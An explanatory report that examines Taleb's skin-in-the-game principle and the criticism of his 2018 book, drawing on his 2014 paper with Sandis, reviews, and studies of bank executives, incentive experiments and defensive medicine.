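# Criticism of Taleb's skin-in-the-game principle and of his 2018 book

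## What does the skin-in-the-game principle claim?

People have skin in the game when they bear a share of the harm if their own decisions or advice go wrong. A fund manager who keeps most of her savings in her own fund has skin in the game, but a consultant who collects the same fee whatever happens to the client does not. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and uncertainty, uses the phrase to mean a stake in the losses (the downside), whereas in finance it often means little more than a stake in the profits. His general rule of ethics and risk management is that people whose decisions can harm others should bear part of that harm. *Skin in the Game* (Taleb, 2018) brought the rule to a wide public, and most of the published criticism concerns that book.

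Taleb had already worked out a more careful version with the philosopher Constantine Sandis in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2014). They hold that anyone involved in an action that might harm others must face some damage too, whatever the context. They call this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people can apply without calculation, and it needs no state to enforce it. For example, a diner can refuse food that the cook will not eat, and an investor can ignore a forecaster who loses nothing by being wrong.

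Taleb and Sandis call the rule "certainly necessary" but "perhaps not sufficient". A banker who ruins himself along with his depositors shows that exposure can fail to prevent a disaster. Taleb and Sandis grant this, and in a footnote they allow that overconfident chief executives may take more risk because they have invested in their own companies. To refute the claim that the rule is necessary, a critic needs an arrangement that protects people well from hidden risks even though the people in charge stand to lose nothing.

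Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, a conflict of interest in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) without bearing the full results. The usual remedies are better contracts and closer monitoring. Taleb and Sandis think skin in the game is necessary because these remedies fail where outcomes have fat tails, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total gain or loss. The principal can then learn very little from a long record of good years, because the event that decides the total may not have happened yet. The agent may be unable to estimate its probability either, but he knows which disasters would leave him unharmed.

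Taleb and Sandis take their historical model from the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian laws of about 3,800 years ago. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to die. They call this the best risk-management rule ever, because a builder knows more about a house than the client or an inspector and can most easily hide cost-cutting in the foundations. The full text, reprinted in Mount Royal University's *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014), goes further than their summary. If the collapse killed the owner's son, the builder's son was to die; for a slave the builder owed another slave, and for ruined property he owed restitution and a new house at his own expense. The commentary in Fordham University's *Ancient History Sourcebook* adds that no evidence survives of how such death sentences were carried out. The code is therefore evidence that the idea is very old,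 but not that it made Babylonian houses safer.

### Fairness, incentives and the filter

Taleb's rule combines a moral claim with two claims about cause and effect, and critics often run them together.

The fairness claim is that it is wrong to keep the gains of a risk while others bear its losses, regardless of how this affects decisions. Taleb and Sandis present it as a constraint that any decent moral theory should respect, and they trace the same concern for symmetry through "an eye for an eye", the Golden Rule and Kant's universal law. They do not accept bad luck as a defence. They argue that someone who knows that one in a thousand acts of a certain type ends in tragedy may not perform thousands of them and then plead that each was safe. They apply the same reasoning to two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. In their view, both have done something as bad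 as manslaughter because both exposed other people to the risk of being killed.

The claimed incentive effect is that people take more care when they stand to lose something. This is a standard idea in economics, and researchers can test it with experiments or field data.

The less familiar filter effect is that exposure removes bad risk-takers over time, so the system improves even if no individual learns anything. A dangerous driver shares the road with the people he endangers, so he eventually crashes and stops killing others. An unskilled forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt and stops misleading clients. Taleb and Sandis match the two effects to two kinds of people. In the short term, exposure deters the crook, who knows that he is passing on a risk. The fool, who has mistaken luck for skill, does not see the threat, so exposure does not deter him and removes him only in the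 long term.

The book emphasises filtering out people who make errors more than deterring them. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the central passage, from pages 13 and 14, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*. In it, Taleb writes that people do not learn much from mistakes and that "it is the system that learns", by selecting those less prone to a given error and eliminating the rest. In the prologue to the paperback, Penguin's *Skin in the Game* (2019), he more bluntly calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence". His evidence there is that bad pilots are at the bottom of the Atlantic and bad drivers are in the cemetery. He gives no figures for how much of the improvement in transport safety came from their removal rather than from better aircraft, roads and training.

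Any of these claims could be false without the others being false. An experiment in which people exposed to losses made worse decisions would weaken the incentive claim but not the fairness claim. A field in which failure never forced anyone out would have no filter, even if everyone in it were afraid of losing.

### The model of hidden risk

In the paper, Taleb and Sandis model an agent who shares in gains, pays nothing towards losses, and keeps the job until the first loss. Let g be the agent's share of the gains, E the average gain in a good year, and F the chance that a year is good. They assume that the years are independent and all have the same odds.

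The chance of exactly k good years followed by a bad one is F multiplied by itself k times, then by (1 − F). Weighting each possible k by its chance and adding up gives the expected number of good years before the first loss, which is F/(1 − F). Each of those years pays the agent g × E on average. Over a long enough horizon the agent therefore expects about

g × E × F/(1 − F).

This expression does not include the size of the loss, so an agent can raise his expected pay by making losses rarer, even if each loss becomes so large that the investment loses money overall.

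An example invented for this report illustrates the effect. Two managers each receive a fifth of the gains (g = 0.2), and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | gains 10, chance 0.6 | gains 10, chance 0.95 |
| Bad year | loses 10, chance 0.4 | loses 250, chance 0.05 |
| Average result per year | +2 | −3 |
| Expected good years before the first loss | 1.5 | 19 |
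| Manager's expected pay | 3 | 38 |
| Investors' expected total through the first loss, after that pay | +2 | −98 |

Fund B is a bad investment, but it pays its manager very well. The manager can expect to earn 0.2 × 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 38, compared with 0.2 × 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 3 for the manager of the sound fund. The formula assumes an unlimited horizon, which somewhat overstates the earnings of B's manager, but over a twenty-year career that manager could still expect about 24.

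Investors would have trouble noticing this, because Fund B has a 60 per cent chance of showing ten gains in ten years, while Fund A has well under a 1 per cent chance. Taleb and Sandis generalise the point with a distribution in which the worst outcomes are rare and enormous, the mirror image of the "eighty-twenty" pattern of wealth. More than 90 per cent of observations are better than the true average. The damage grows if clients send more money to managers with smooth records, since the fund is then at its largest when it fails. Their example is IndyMac, an American lender that took on more and more risk until it collapsed in the subprime crisis. In a newspaper column excerpted in CJR's *One Black Swan You'll Never See* (2009), Taleb had described the same mismatch between bonuses, which arrive every year, and the trades behind them, which blow up every five to twenty years.

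If the managers must also pay a fifth of the first loss, the manager of A expects 3 − 2 = 1 and the manager of B expects 38 − 50 = −12, so B is no longer worth running. But if their share of the loss is below about 15 per cent, B's manager still expects to do better than A's. This is hard to reconcile with Taleb's suggestion in *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Stanford University (2013), that even small losses would be enough, provided they act as a disincentive.

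The model describes a temptation well, but it does not show how many bankers give in to it or whether they foresee the loss of 250. Having to share that loss will not change the decision of a manager who sincerely believes that B is safe, because he does not expect the loss. The model also does not demonstrate the filter effect, since the agent leaves after the first loss even with no skin in the game. In Fund B, the agent leaves after nineteen good years on average, and by then the investors' money is gone.

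### What the paper allows

Taleb and Sandis attach several qualifications to the rule, which some later objections overlook. One is that reputation counts as exposure. A surgeon who loses future patients after a visible mistake has skin in the game without any further penalty. Taleb and Sandis are concerned with cases where reputation is not enough, because the gains are too large, the person can shift the blame, or the harm arrives late and nobody can trace it. They put bureaucrats in this last group. They also think that in finance and government reputation has little to do with a person's actual record.

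Penalties can also be monetary. Hammurabi's law need not be applied literally, and Taleb and Sandis cite a discussion of "an eye for an eye" in the Babylonian Talmud. If the rule were literal, a blind man could put out other people's eyes with impunity. The penalty only has to be severe enough to discourage the act, so a person who provides a service need not run the same physical risk as the customer. Taleb and Sandis say that this solves many of the problems that the division of labour creates.

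The principle requires people to use their own products only when they have reason to. A cook should taste the food, and a mechanic should be ready to take random flights in the helicopters he repairs. But a barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should not take it unless he is ill.

These concessions make the rule much easier to live with than the Babylonian original, but also less precise. If a lost reputation counts, nearly every professional has some skin in the game, and the question becomes whether they have enough. The paper gives no way to measure that. Taleb and Sandis are stricter about decisions that could endanger a whole system, which they say certain people should never make. Where nobody can enforce exposure, they would limit the harm an error can do, mainly by moving decisions from central governments to municipalities.

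### What the 2018 book adds

The book uses Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, as an example. Rubin received more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the crash of 2008. Taxpayers then rescued the bank, and Rubin, as Taleb tells it, blamed an unforeseeable event and paid nothing back. Taleb uses the name "Bob Rubin trade" for any arrangement in which one person keeps past gains and strangers cover the eventual loss. He had used the example before the book, and Ralph Nader discussed it in Common Dreams (2012). Mises Wire's *Under the Skin*, a sympathetic review, treats Rubin as a stand-in for bankers in general, which seems the fairest reading. The pay and the bailout illustrate the asymmetry well, but they cannot show whether Rubin would have acted differently with his own fortune at stake.

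Taleb criticizes policy advisers more harshly than bankers. His "interventionistas" are the commentators and officials who promoted the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the removal of Libya's leader in 2011, and he names Bill Kristol and Thomas Friedman among them. Iraqis and Libyans suffered for the mistake, while its advocates stayed comfortable at home and went on to recommend the same treatment for Syria. From this he draws a stricter rule than the one in the 2014 paper: "those who don't take risks should never be involved in making decisions". This wording excludes a type of person, whereas the 2014 rule would let an adviser qualify by accepting some exposure.

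Taleb objects that academics answer only to one another. In *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) contrasts them with plumbers, whose customers judge the work, and predicts that any trade judged by peers will eventually rot. By the same test, he accepts dentists as experts but rejects epidemiologists because, he says, they get no feedback from reality. The paper had already proposed to stop economists from teaching practitioners. In the book, Taleb attacks a whole educated class, the "Intellectual Yet Idiot", and describes the populist movements of 2014 to 2018 as a rebellion against it, in a passage quoted by the reviewer Christopher Silvester.

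Taleb also applies the principle much more widely, and hostile reviewers drew much of their material from these applications. He has chapters on employment as a form of ownership, on inequality, on how a stubborn minority can impose its diet on everyone else, on news, virtue and religious worship, and on why an idea that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer. Some of these follow from the rule about harm to others. But in the religious chapters, skin in the game means sacrifice as proof of belief, and the chapter on stubborn minorities is about how preferences spread, which has little to do with who bears the consequences of a mistake.

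## What did reviewers object to in the book?

Reviewers objected to the evidence Taleb offers for the principle that people should share in the harm they cause, to the way he treats his opponents, and to his habit of exempting himself. Few rejected the principle itself, and only some of their objections count against it.

### Princes, lamb and sandwich shops

Taleb argues mostly from anecdotes, and Zoe Williams, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, disputed several of them. One concerns Prince Andrew, who flew helicopters in the Falklands War of 1982 and whom Taleb presents as a modern royal accepting danger. His ancient example is the Roman emperor Julian, who died fighting the Persians. Two examples cannot establish what rulers usually did, or whether those who fought made better decisions. Julian is also an odd choice, since he had launched the invasion in which he died. Seliger (2018),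 a blogger who liked the book, gives a better military example, citing the writer Thomas Ricks's argument that American generals are now rarely removed even for incompetence, while the soldiers under them can be killed.

Williams also disputed two claims that readers can check against figures. In his chapter on stubborn minorities, Taleb says that close to 70 per cent of the lamb Britain imports from New Zealand is halal, and that close to 10 per cent of Subway sandwich shops in Britain are halal-only, although practising Muslims are a very small part of the population. He takes this as evidence that a few people who refuse to compromise can determine what everyone else eats. Williams attributed the high share of halal lamb to New Zealand's trade with the Middle East.

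The history supports her. According to *Volume and value of exports*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the country's meat board won a contract in 1979 to sell Iran 200,000 tonnes of lamb over four years, all of which had to be halal. The percentage is not far off, and may be too low. An undated American trade note, *Halal Slaughter*, put the halal share of New Zealand's sheep slaughter at about 78 per cent in the late 1990s, and the Meat Industry Association's *Halal Processing* (2024) puts it above 90 per cent for sheep and cattle. Yet only 37 per cent of red-meat exports carried a halal certificate in 2023/24. Exporters use halal slaughter for nearly all animals so that they can sell different cuts of one carcass in different countries.

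This is the mechanism Taleb describes. Some buyers insist on a strict standard, the rest do not mind, and the producer adopts it for all. But the buyers who first insisted were in Iran, so the example provides little evidence about the influence of Muslims in Britain.

The Subway figure is roughly right too. IBTimes UK's *Subway Returns Halal Search Option to Website After Sharia Law Storm* counts 185 halal shops, and Snopes' *Did Subway Remove Pork Products from Their Menu?* gives a total of 1,500 shops in the United Kingdom and Ireland, so about 12 per cent were halal. The share is about 11 per cent if the total is more than 1,700, as in Rose's *The Sorry Subway Saga*. But Subway explained that it considers the local population when it opens new shops, and nearly nine in ten shops kept their ham. In Bristol, only two of the 24 shops were halal. If a stubborn minority had determined the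 menu, the other 22 would have dropped ham too. Dropping pork loses customers, whereas an indifferent eater gives up nothing by eating halal lamb, so Subway served different neighbourhoods differently.

These corrections do not affect the skin-in-the-game principle, because the chapter is about how preferences spread, but they do give readers a reason to check Taleb's other examples before relying on them. Even Poole (2018), in a mostly hostile New Statesman review, *Why author Nassim Nicholas Taleb is the ideal public thinker*, admires the chapter's explanation of why nut-free food is now so common when so few people have the allergy.

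### The "Intellectual Yet Idiot"

Taleb's "Intellectual Yet Idiot", or IYI, is an educated person who tells others how to live and never suffers the consequences of being wrong. The portrait is partly comic, as the IYI eats cucumber sandwiches at literary festivals and "doesn't even deadlift". Kling also quotes Taleb's list, from page 124, of twenty-five things the IYI has been wrong about, including Stalinism, lobotomies, the Iraq war, trans fats, gym machines, marathon running, p-values and the fraudster Bernie Madoff.

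Different people made these mistakes, and other educated people exposed many of them. Taleb does not count what the same class got right. People who had plenty to lose made several of the errors. Madoff's clients had entrusted their savings to him, and marathon runners risk their own knees. The list therefore cannot show that a lack of exposure caused the errors. Gene Callahan, who discloses that he is Taleb's colleague, gives a more serious version of the charge in *Under the Skin*, his sympathetic review for the journal Modern Age. He says that IYIs trust statistical studies without understanding statistics, and scorn traditions that have survived for thousands of years. He thinks this makes them a danger to good government.

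Reviewers found Taleb's insults tiresome. The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) remarks that a list of the feuds in the book would fill the rest of the review. Taleb suggests that swearing on Twitter signals freedom and competence, but the reviewer suggests that it may hide poor arguments. Glenn Altschuler, reviewing the book for the Inquirer, calls Taleb "snide" and "smug" and objects to a passage that describes whole professions as "literally mentally deranged" because they never face the consequences of their actions.

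Taleb's harshest attack is on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over the course of history. Taleb calls him a "science journalist" and reports that he and a collaborator, Pasquale Cirillo, examined the data and found that Pinker did not understand his own numbers. In Skeptic's *Dead Weight* (2019), Chris Edwards complains that Taleb never properly explains what Pinker got wrong. Fat tails provide a serious argument against Pinker. If a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, several peaceful decades are weak evidence of a lasting decline, just as ten good years are weak evidence that a fund is safe. The passage that Edwards quotes does not include this reasoning.

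Taleb's rudeness does not make his principle false, but the principle encourages him to judge the speaker instead of the argument. He advises people to ignore those who have nothing to lose. That is sensible when the listener cannot check a claim, such as one about the foundations of a house or the hidden risks in a fund. But Pinker's tables are public, and their accuracy does not depend on what he has to lose.

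### Taleb's own exposure

The Economist makes a more damaging objection about Libya, where NATO intervened in 2011 against the government of Muammar Qaddafi. Taleb condemns the intervention's supporters for risking nothing themselves. The Economist answers that Taleb has no skin in that game either, since he has never run for office or had to put a policy into action. It says the people with skin in the game were the citizens of Benghazi, who might have been slaughtered if NATO had stayed away. The review adds that inaction also has victims, as in Rwanda, and concludes that a humbler analyst would have acknowledged these awkward counterfactuals.

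Taleb's defenders point to the results of intervention. Aaron Renn, in City Journal, describes Libya after Qaddafi as a ruined country with terrorists and slave markets. David Gordon's favourable Mises Institute review quotes a better argument from the book, that people should avoid an action with a big downside if they have no idea of the outcome. Taleb also adopts what he calls the Silver Rule, which is not to treat others as you would not like them to treat you. Kling quotes him as taking this to mean that people should mind their own business. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to act, and a person who advises staying out imposes no risk on anyone.

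This defence works only if staying out is the safe choice. For the people of Benghazi it may have been the more dangerous one, and nobody could be sure of the outcome either way. The state of Libya after the intervention does not show what would have happened without it. By Altschuler's account, Taleb even insists that the Middle East would be far better off now if outsiders had left it alone. Nobody can observe that alternative history, and Taleb would lose nothing if he were wrong about it.

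Taleb may be right about Libya, since a person with nothing at stake can have a good argument. But he cannot use that defence for himself and deny it to the interventionists, so the objection applies to his principle, at least as a rule about whom to listen to. The rule also gives no guidance when the people at risk disagree. Libyans who wanted protection from Qaddafi and Libyans who feared the collapse of the state both had skin in the game. The objection is weaker against the fairness claim, because it is still reasonable to say that advisers whose wars go badly should lose something.

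Poole makes a lighter charge of the same kind. He argues that because Taleb is a wealthy former trader who boasts that he does not need anyone's money, he has no skin in the game of writing books "beyond the self-image he is so desperate to burnish". That exception makes the charge much weaker, because Taleb and Sandis count reputation as exposure. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Skin in the Game, the new Nassim Taleb book* (2018) says that Taleb did have skin in the game. His years of trading are a good reason to take him seriously on financial risk, but not on Libya, religion or diet.

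### Does the book hold together?

Poole complains that Taleb uses major concepts several chapters before explaining them. Renn says the book sometimes feels like a collection of essays, many of which Taleb had already posted online, and Silvester thinks Taleb needed an editor. Taleb writes on page 44 of the book that he arranged the material by how deeply it interested him and had no wish to make reviewing easy. Marginal Revolution does find a common theme in the danger of confusing what works on a small scale with what works on a large one.

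In *Skin in the Review*, published in Law & Liberty, the philosopher James Bruce calls the remarks on skin in the game and hidden asymmetries "interesting and true" but thinks they fill perhaps a third of the book. He says much of the rest is unreliable, especially what it says about other philosophers.

Pascal's wager is his clearest example. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, because a believer gains everything if God exists and loses little if he does not. Taleb objects that this offers religion as a free option, with a possible gain but no risk, and so no skin in the game. Gordon counts this among the book's most original passages. But Bruce points out that Pascal goes on to tell the doubter how to acquire belief. He advises learning from people who now "stake all their possessions", and taking holy water and having masses said as they did. Pascal therefore asks for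 the commitment that Taleb says is missing.

Bruce argues that Taleb also reverses Robert Nozick's argument. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience he liked, and argued that most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Taleb dismisses the thought experiment as nonsense that only an academic who never took a risk could believe. Yet Nozick's conclusion favours a life of real action, which supports Taleb's own view. In both cases Taleb loses a potential ally, but his principle does not depend on either reading.

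Another of Bruce's objections does involve the principle. Taleb wants the rich to face a real chance of losing their position, and he says the system must be able to "destroy the strong". He also sympathises with a shoemaker in Westchester County who just wants to go on being a shoemaker, so he is open to some protection from trade. Bruce asks where the shoemaker's skin in the game is if the state protects him from competition. Taleb could answer that the shoemaker threatens nobody, while a bank that needs a bailout does. That answer is consistent with the 2014 rule about harm to others, but it would require Taleb to give up the broader claim that everyone's position should be at risk.

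Both friends and critics of Taleb object to his view of religious belief as a set of rules that help communities survive rare disasters. Gordon replies that religions also make claims about reality that people must assess directly. Callahan objects that Taleb leaves no room for a religion to be true and worth respecting even if its effects were disastrous.

Reviewers, including hostile ones, thought much better of the chapters on risk. These chapters explain why a risk spread across a group differs from a risk that one person takes repeatedly. Poole calls this discussion "brilliant", and none of the objections to the book weakens its argument. Callahan illustrates the difference with Russian roulette, in which a player has a one in six chance of dying and otherwise wins $6 million. If a hundred people play once each, the average prize is $5 million. One person who plays a hundred times cannot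 expect $500 million, because his chance of surviving is about one in 80 million.

### Survival as proof

Taleb relies heavily on the Lindy effect, the idea that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where actors used to guess how long Broadway shows would run. A show that had run for three days would probably run for three more, and one that had run for thirty years would probably run for another thirty. Taleb applies this to ideas and institutions but not to people, who have less time left the older they get.

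The Lindy effect holds exactly only for certain patterns of survival. Suppose the chance that an idea lasts beyond t years falls in proportion to 1/tᵃ, with a greater than 1. An idea that has reached age t can then be expected to last another t/(a − 1) years. If a is 2, the expected future equals the past, but if a is 3, it is only half as long. Either way, the formula predicts how long something will last, not whether it is good, and harmful practices such as slavery have lasted for thousands of years.

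Taleb writes that anything that hinders survival is irrational, and that "everything that survives survives for a reason", a line Altschuler calls fatuous. In *Book Review*, in Frontiers in Psychology, Perezgonzalez (2018) argues that the academic science Taleb attacks has survived too, so by Taleb's own test it ought to count as rational.

Taleb has a logical answer to this objection. If whatever hinders survival is irrational, it does not follow that whatever survives is rational, and a bad institution may survive for a bad reason, such as a subsidy. He would probably answer that survival counts only where failure could have eliminated the survivor, and that academics are safe because they judge one another. But this restriction also applies to the traditions he admires, since states protected many religions for centuries. A practice's age therefore proves little unless one also knows what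 could have ended it. This affects the filter claim, which depends on a filter that removes the bad and keeps the good.

Perezgonzalez still thinks scientists can learn from the book. Researchers choose their methods and decide what to publish, while readers suffer the consequences if the findings are wrong, as many discovered when psychologists failed to replicate well-known results. He recommends better statistical training and what Taleb calls "soul in the game", which means doing careful work for the sake of honour even when cutting corners would be more rewarding.

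### Taleb's answers to reviewers

One of the book's two replies to its critics is that the IYI cannot tell satire from literal statement (page 127). This is a fair answer to anyone who takes the cucumber sandwiches seriously. Bruce responds with Adam Smith's remark about the man who finds that only he laughs at his jests. The reply also does not defend the Subway figures, the account of Pascal or the argument about Libya, which Taleb offers in earnest.

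Taleb's other reply is that reviewers are "bad middlemen", because readers judge a review by how plausible and well written it is and rarely find out whether it describes the book accurately. Edwards gives him some support by summarising the argument as a claim that people must suffer consequences so that they can learn from their mistakes, which misses Taleb's emphasis on the filter. Taleb is right that a careless reviewer risks little, but his favourable reviewers risk no more than the hostile ones, and a reader who doubts Bruce on Pascal can check Pascal's text.

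## Does bearing the downside lead to better decisions?

The incentive effect is the easiest part of Taleb's principle to test, and economists have studied it in students, bank chief executives and doctors. Their studies were not about Taleb, and each covers only part of what he means by exposure. The filter effect is harder to measure, and much of the case against it relies on arithmetic and on Taleb's own arguments about rare events.

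### Higher stakes and reasoning errors

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested in *Cognitive Biases* whether people reason better when a lot of money depends on the answer. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that most people get wrong. Each student answered two questions for no extra pay, then two more with a bonus on offer. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal sum for a laboratory experiment, or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

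In one problem, students had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive scan has breast cancer, given that 1 per cent of women have it, the scan detects 80 per cent of cases, and 9.6 per cent of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8 per cent, because out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, but so do about 950 of the healthy ones. People usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other problems tested whether students could check a logical rule, ignore an irrelevant number when making an estimate, or resist an obvious wrong answer to a short puzzle.

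Students playing for the large bonus spent 39 per cent longer on each question than those playing for the small one, but they made detectably fewer errors in only one of the six tasks, the short puzzles, where correct answers rose from 38 to about 48 per cent. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. For the more abstract problems, the data rule out an improvement of more than 4 percentage points, but for some of the others a gain of up to 18 points remains possible. A group of 68 researchers and Harvard students had predicted much larger gains.

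The students evidently tried harder, but most of them did not know how to solve the problems. This fits Taleb's own view that individuals learn little and that exposure to losses does not deter people who cannot see the risk.

The experiment also differs from the situations Taleb has in mind. The students took part in a single session, in which they could win money but not lose any, and they faced no prospect of ruin. They could not decline a question they did not understand, whereas an investor who is unsure can stay out of the market. Enke and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, higher stakes often changed behaviour dramatically when people chose how much risk to accept or played games against one another. Bearing the downside might therefore make people more cautious without making them better at judging probabilities, and in many cases Taleb would be satisfied with caution.

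### Bank chiefs before 2008

If exposure made bankers careful, the banks whose chiefs had the most to lose should have done better in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks. Using holdings at the end of 2006, they calculated how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain from a 1 per cent rise in the bank's share price, and compared this with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

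The median holding of shares and options was worth $35.6 million, and the median chief executive held about eight times a year's pay. But banks whose chief executives had larger dollar stakes did worse. After allowing for the bank's size and some other differences, a stake one standard deviation larger (nearly five times as many dollars) was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no clear relation to returns, so the result depends on how one measures exposure. The result is also only a correlation, but neither measure suggests that larger stakes protected the banks.

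The chief executives also did not see the crisis coming and get out. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them had hedged. Their losses on their shares averaged $31.5 million, with a median of $5.1 million. They most likely believed the risks were good for their shareholders and for themselves.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that executives' losses give a misleading picture because they leave out what the executives had already taken home. They added up nine years of payments to the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008.

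| Top five executives, millions of January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Gain over their initial holdings | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief, lost $931 million on paper from the peak of the share price but was still about $220 million better off than in 2000. James Cayne of Bear Stearns gained only about $28 million by the same measure. Neither bank made its executives repay a bonus, so executives could profit from good short-term results even if those results made a later collapse more likely, much as in Taleb and Sandis's payoff model.

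Bebchuk and colleagues show that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but say they cannot show that it affected any decision. They also accept that executives who kept so many shares in 2007 did not expect an imminent collapse. And evidence from two failed banks cannot explain why, across 95 banks, the chief executives with more at stake did no better.

A stronger defence of Taleb is that bank shares are the wrong kind of exposure. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, and taxpayers may have to cover the rest. A chief executive whose interests match those of his shareholders may then take risks that suit them but endanger everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves mention research suggesting that tying pay more closely to share prices could make the financial system less safe. This is a fair reply, since Taleb's rule concerns harm to others, but it means that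 the risk of a large personal loss is not enough, because few people will ever have more to lose than Fuld and Cayne did.

Taleb and Sandis partly anticipated the problem in a footnote on overconfident chief executives, which cites work by the economists Malmendier and Tate. They grant that such executives "end up taking more risk because they have skin in the game", but respond that chief executives as a group still have more to gain than to lose, and that those who misunderstand risk are more likely to ruin themselves. Their concession means that the rule can apparently make a danger worse, rather than just failing to remove it. Their point about ruin relies on the filter, which in a bank may remove reckless executives only after depositors have suffered.

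### Doctors and lawsuits

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to be careful, but also a reason to practice defensive medicine, which means ordering tests and treatments to lower their own legal risk, not to help the patient. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains that the extent of defensive medicine is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot.

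Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military health system. Under the rules at the time, soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital. Their families could, and everyone could sue over care in a civilian hospital. When a base hospital closed, many of its patients moved to civilian hospitals. The soldiers who moved gained the right to sue, which their families already had. If the soldiers' treatment changed more than their families' did, the threat of a lawsuit was a likely cause.

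Frakes and Gruber find suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on inpatients by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, they attribute much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests and describe the effect on American health spending as limited. The doctors did respond to the risk of being sued, but mostly by providing additional care that did not measurably help patients.

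This does not refute the claim that some exposure is necessary. Doctors who were safe from lawsuits still had reputations and careers to lose, which Taleb and Sandis count as skin in the game. Rare injuries could also be missing from the statistics. Extra care is not always wasteful, either. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz found in *Public and Private Options in Practice* that military families who used off-base care for childbirth received slightly more intensive treatment and had notably better outcomes. Hospitals on and off base differ in many ways besides the law, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits, but it is a reason not to treat every additional test as defensive.

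Taleb himself writes in the book that attempts to give doctors skin in the game have shifted uncertainty from the doctor to the patient (quoted in *Medicine and Skin in the Game*, Aftab 2023). He blames law and regulation for exposing doctors to the wrong risks. Nat Eliason's reading notes record two of his examples. If hospitals measure success by five-year survival, doctors have a reason to choose radiation over laser surgery, even though radiation tends to cause second tumours and gives worse results over twenty years. If a patient dies soon after a visit, the family may sue the doctor for not prescribing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, even if the evidence for the drug was poor.

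This reply is sensible and explains defensive medicine well, since a doctor is much more likely to be sued over a missed diagnosis than over an unnecessary scan. But if Taleb can call any exposure that works badly the wrong kind, no study can count against his principle. The 2014 paper's rule is only that people face "some damage, regardless of context", and a doctor who fears a lawsuit meets that condition.

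Taleb's defenders could make the principle testable by saying in advance what doctors should stand to lose. For example, they might propose cutting a surgeon's pay if too many patients die within twenty years, and predict that patients will live longer as a result. But many surgeons would retire before the results came in, and the others would have a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

### What the filter selects

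The filter effect can work even if nobody's judgement improves, as long as failure is frequent, quick and easy to trace. A restaurant that serves bad food, for example, soon loses its customers. But Taleb and Sandis are mainly concerned with fat-tailed risks, where a filter can favour the wrong people.

Suppose 1,000 careful fund managers and 1,000 reckless ones start work at the same time, and anyone who fails must leave for good. The careful managers take visible risks. Each year 3 per cent of them fail, and their clients lose little. The reckless managers take hidden risks, so only 1 per cent of them fail each year, but every failure ruins all of the manager's clients. After twenty years about 544 careful managers and 818 reckless ones remain. The reckless managers' share has grown from half to 60 per cent, and after a century it would be 88 per cent.

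The figures are invented, but the result does not depend on weak penalties, because every manager who fails loses his career. The result comes from removing people according to how often they fail, regardless of how much damage they do. This filter helps only if reckless people fail more often than careful ones, and a person who hides risk in rare disasters fails less often.

Taleb could answer that hidden risks tend to go wrong together, so that a crash removes many reckless people at once. The 2008 crisis supports this only modestly. Of the 95 banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed, 77 survived to the end of that year. Other companies bought twelve, and six left the stock exchange because they went bankrupt or no longer met its rules. The government put rescue money into 54 banks in the wider sample of 98. Not all of those would have failed without it, but Taleb has a point when he complains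 that bailouts disable the filter. The filter can work only if someone first makes risk-takers bear their losses. Perezgonzalez compares the situation to the free-rider problem in game theory, in which people who pass their risks to others can easily survive and prosper.

### Taleb's trading record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of events such as wars. His dispute with Taleb raised the question of what survival proves. Taleb and two co-authors had argued that single forecasts are of little use where outcomes have fat tails. Tetlock and two colleagues disagreed and challenged Taleb's side to be open about how its own investment strategies, which aim to profit from sudden market jumps, had performed.

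Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) respond in *The Probability Conflation* that a single trading record proves nothing, particularly since such records can hide tail risks. They point out that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. In a footnote, they add that qualified investors have always had access to the audited returns.

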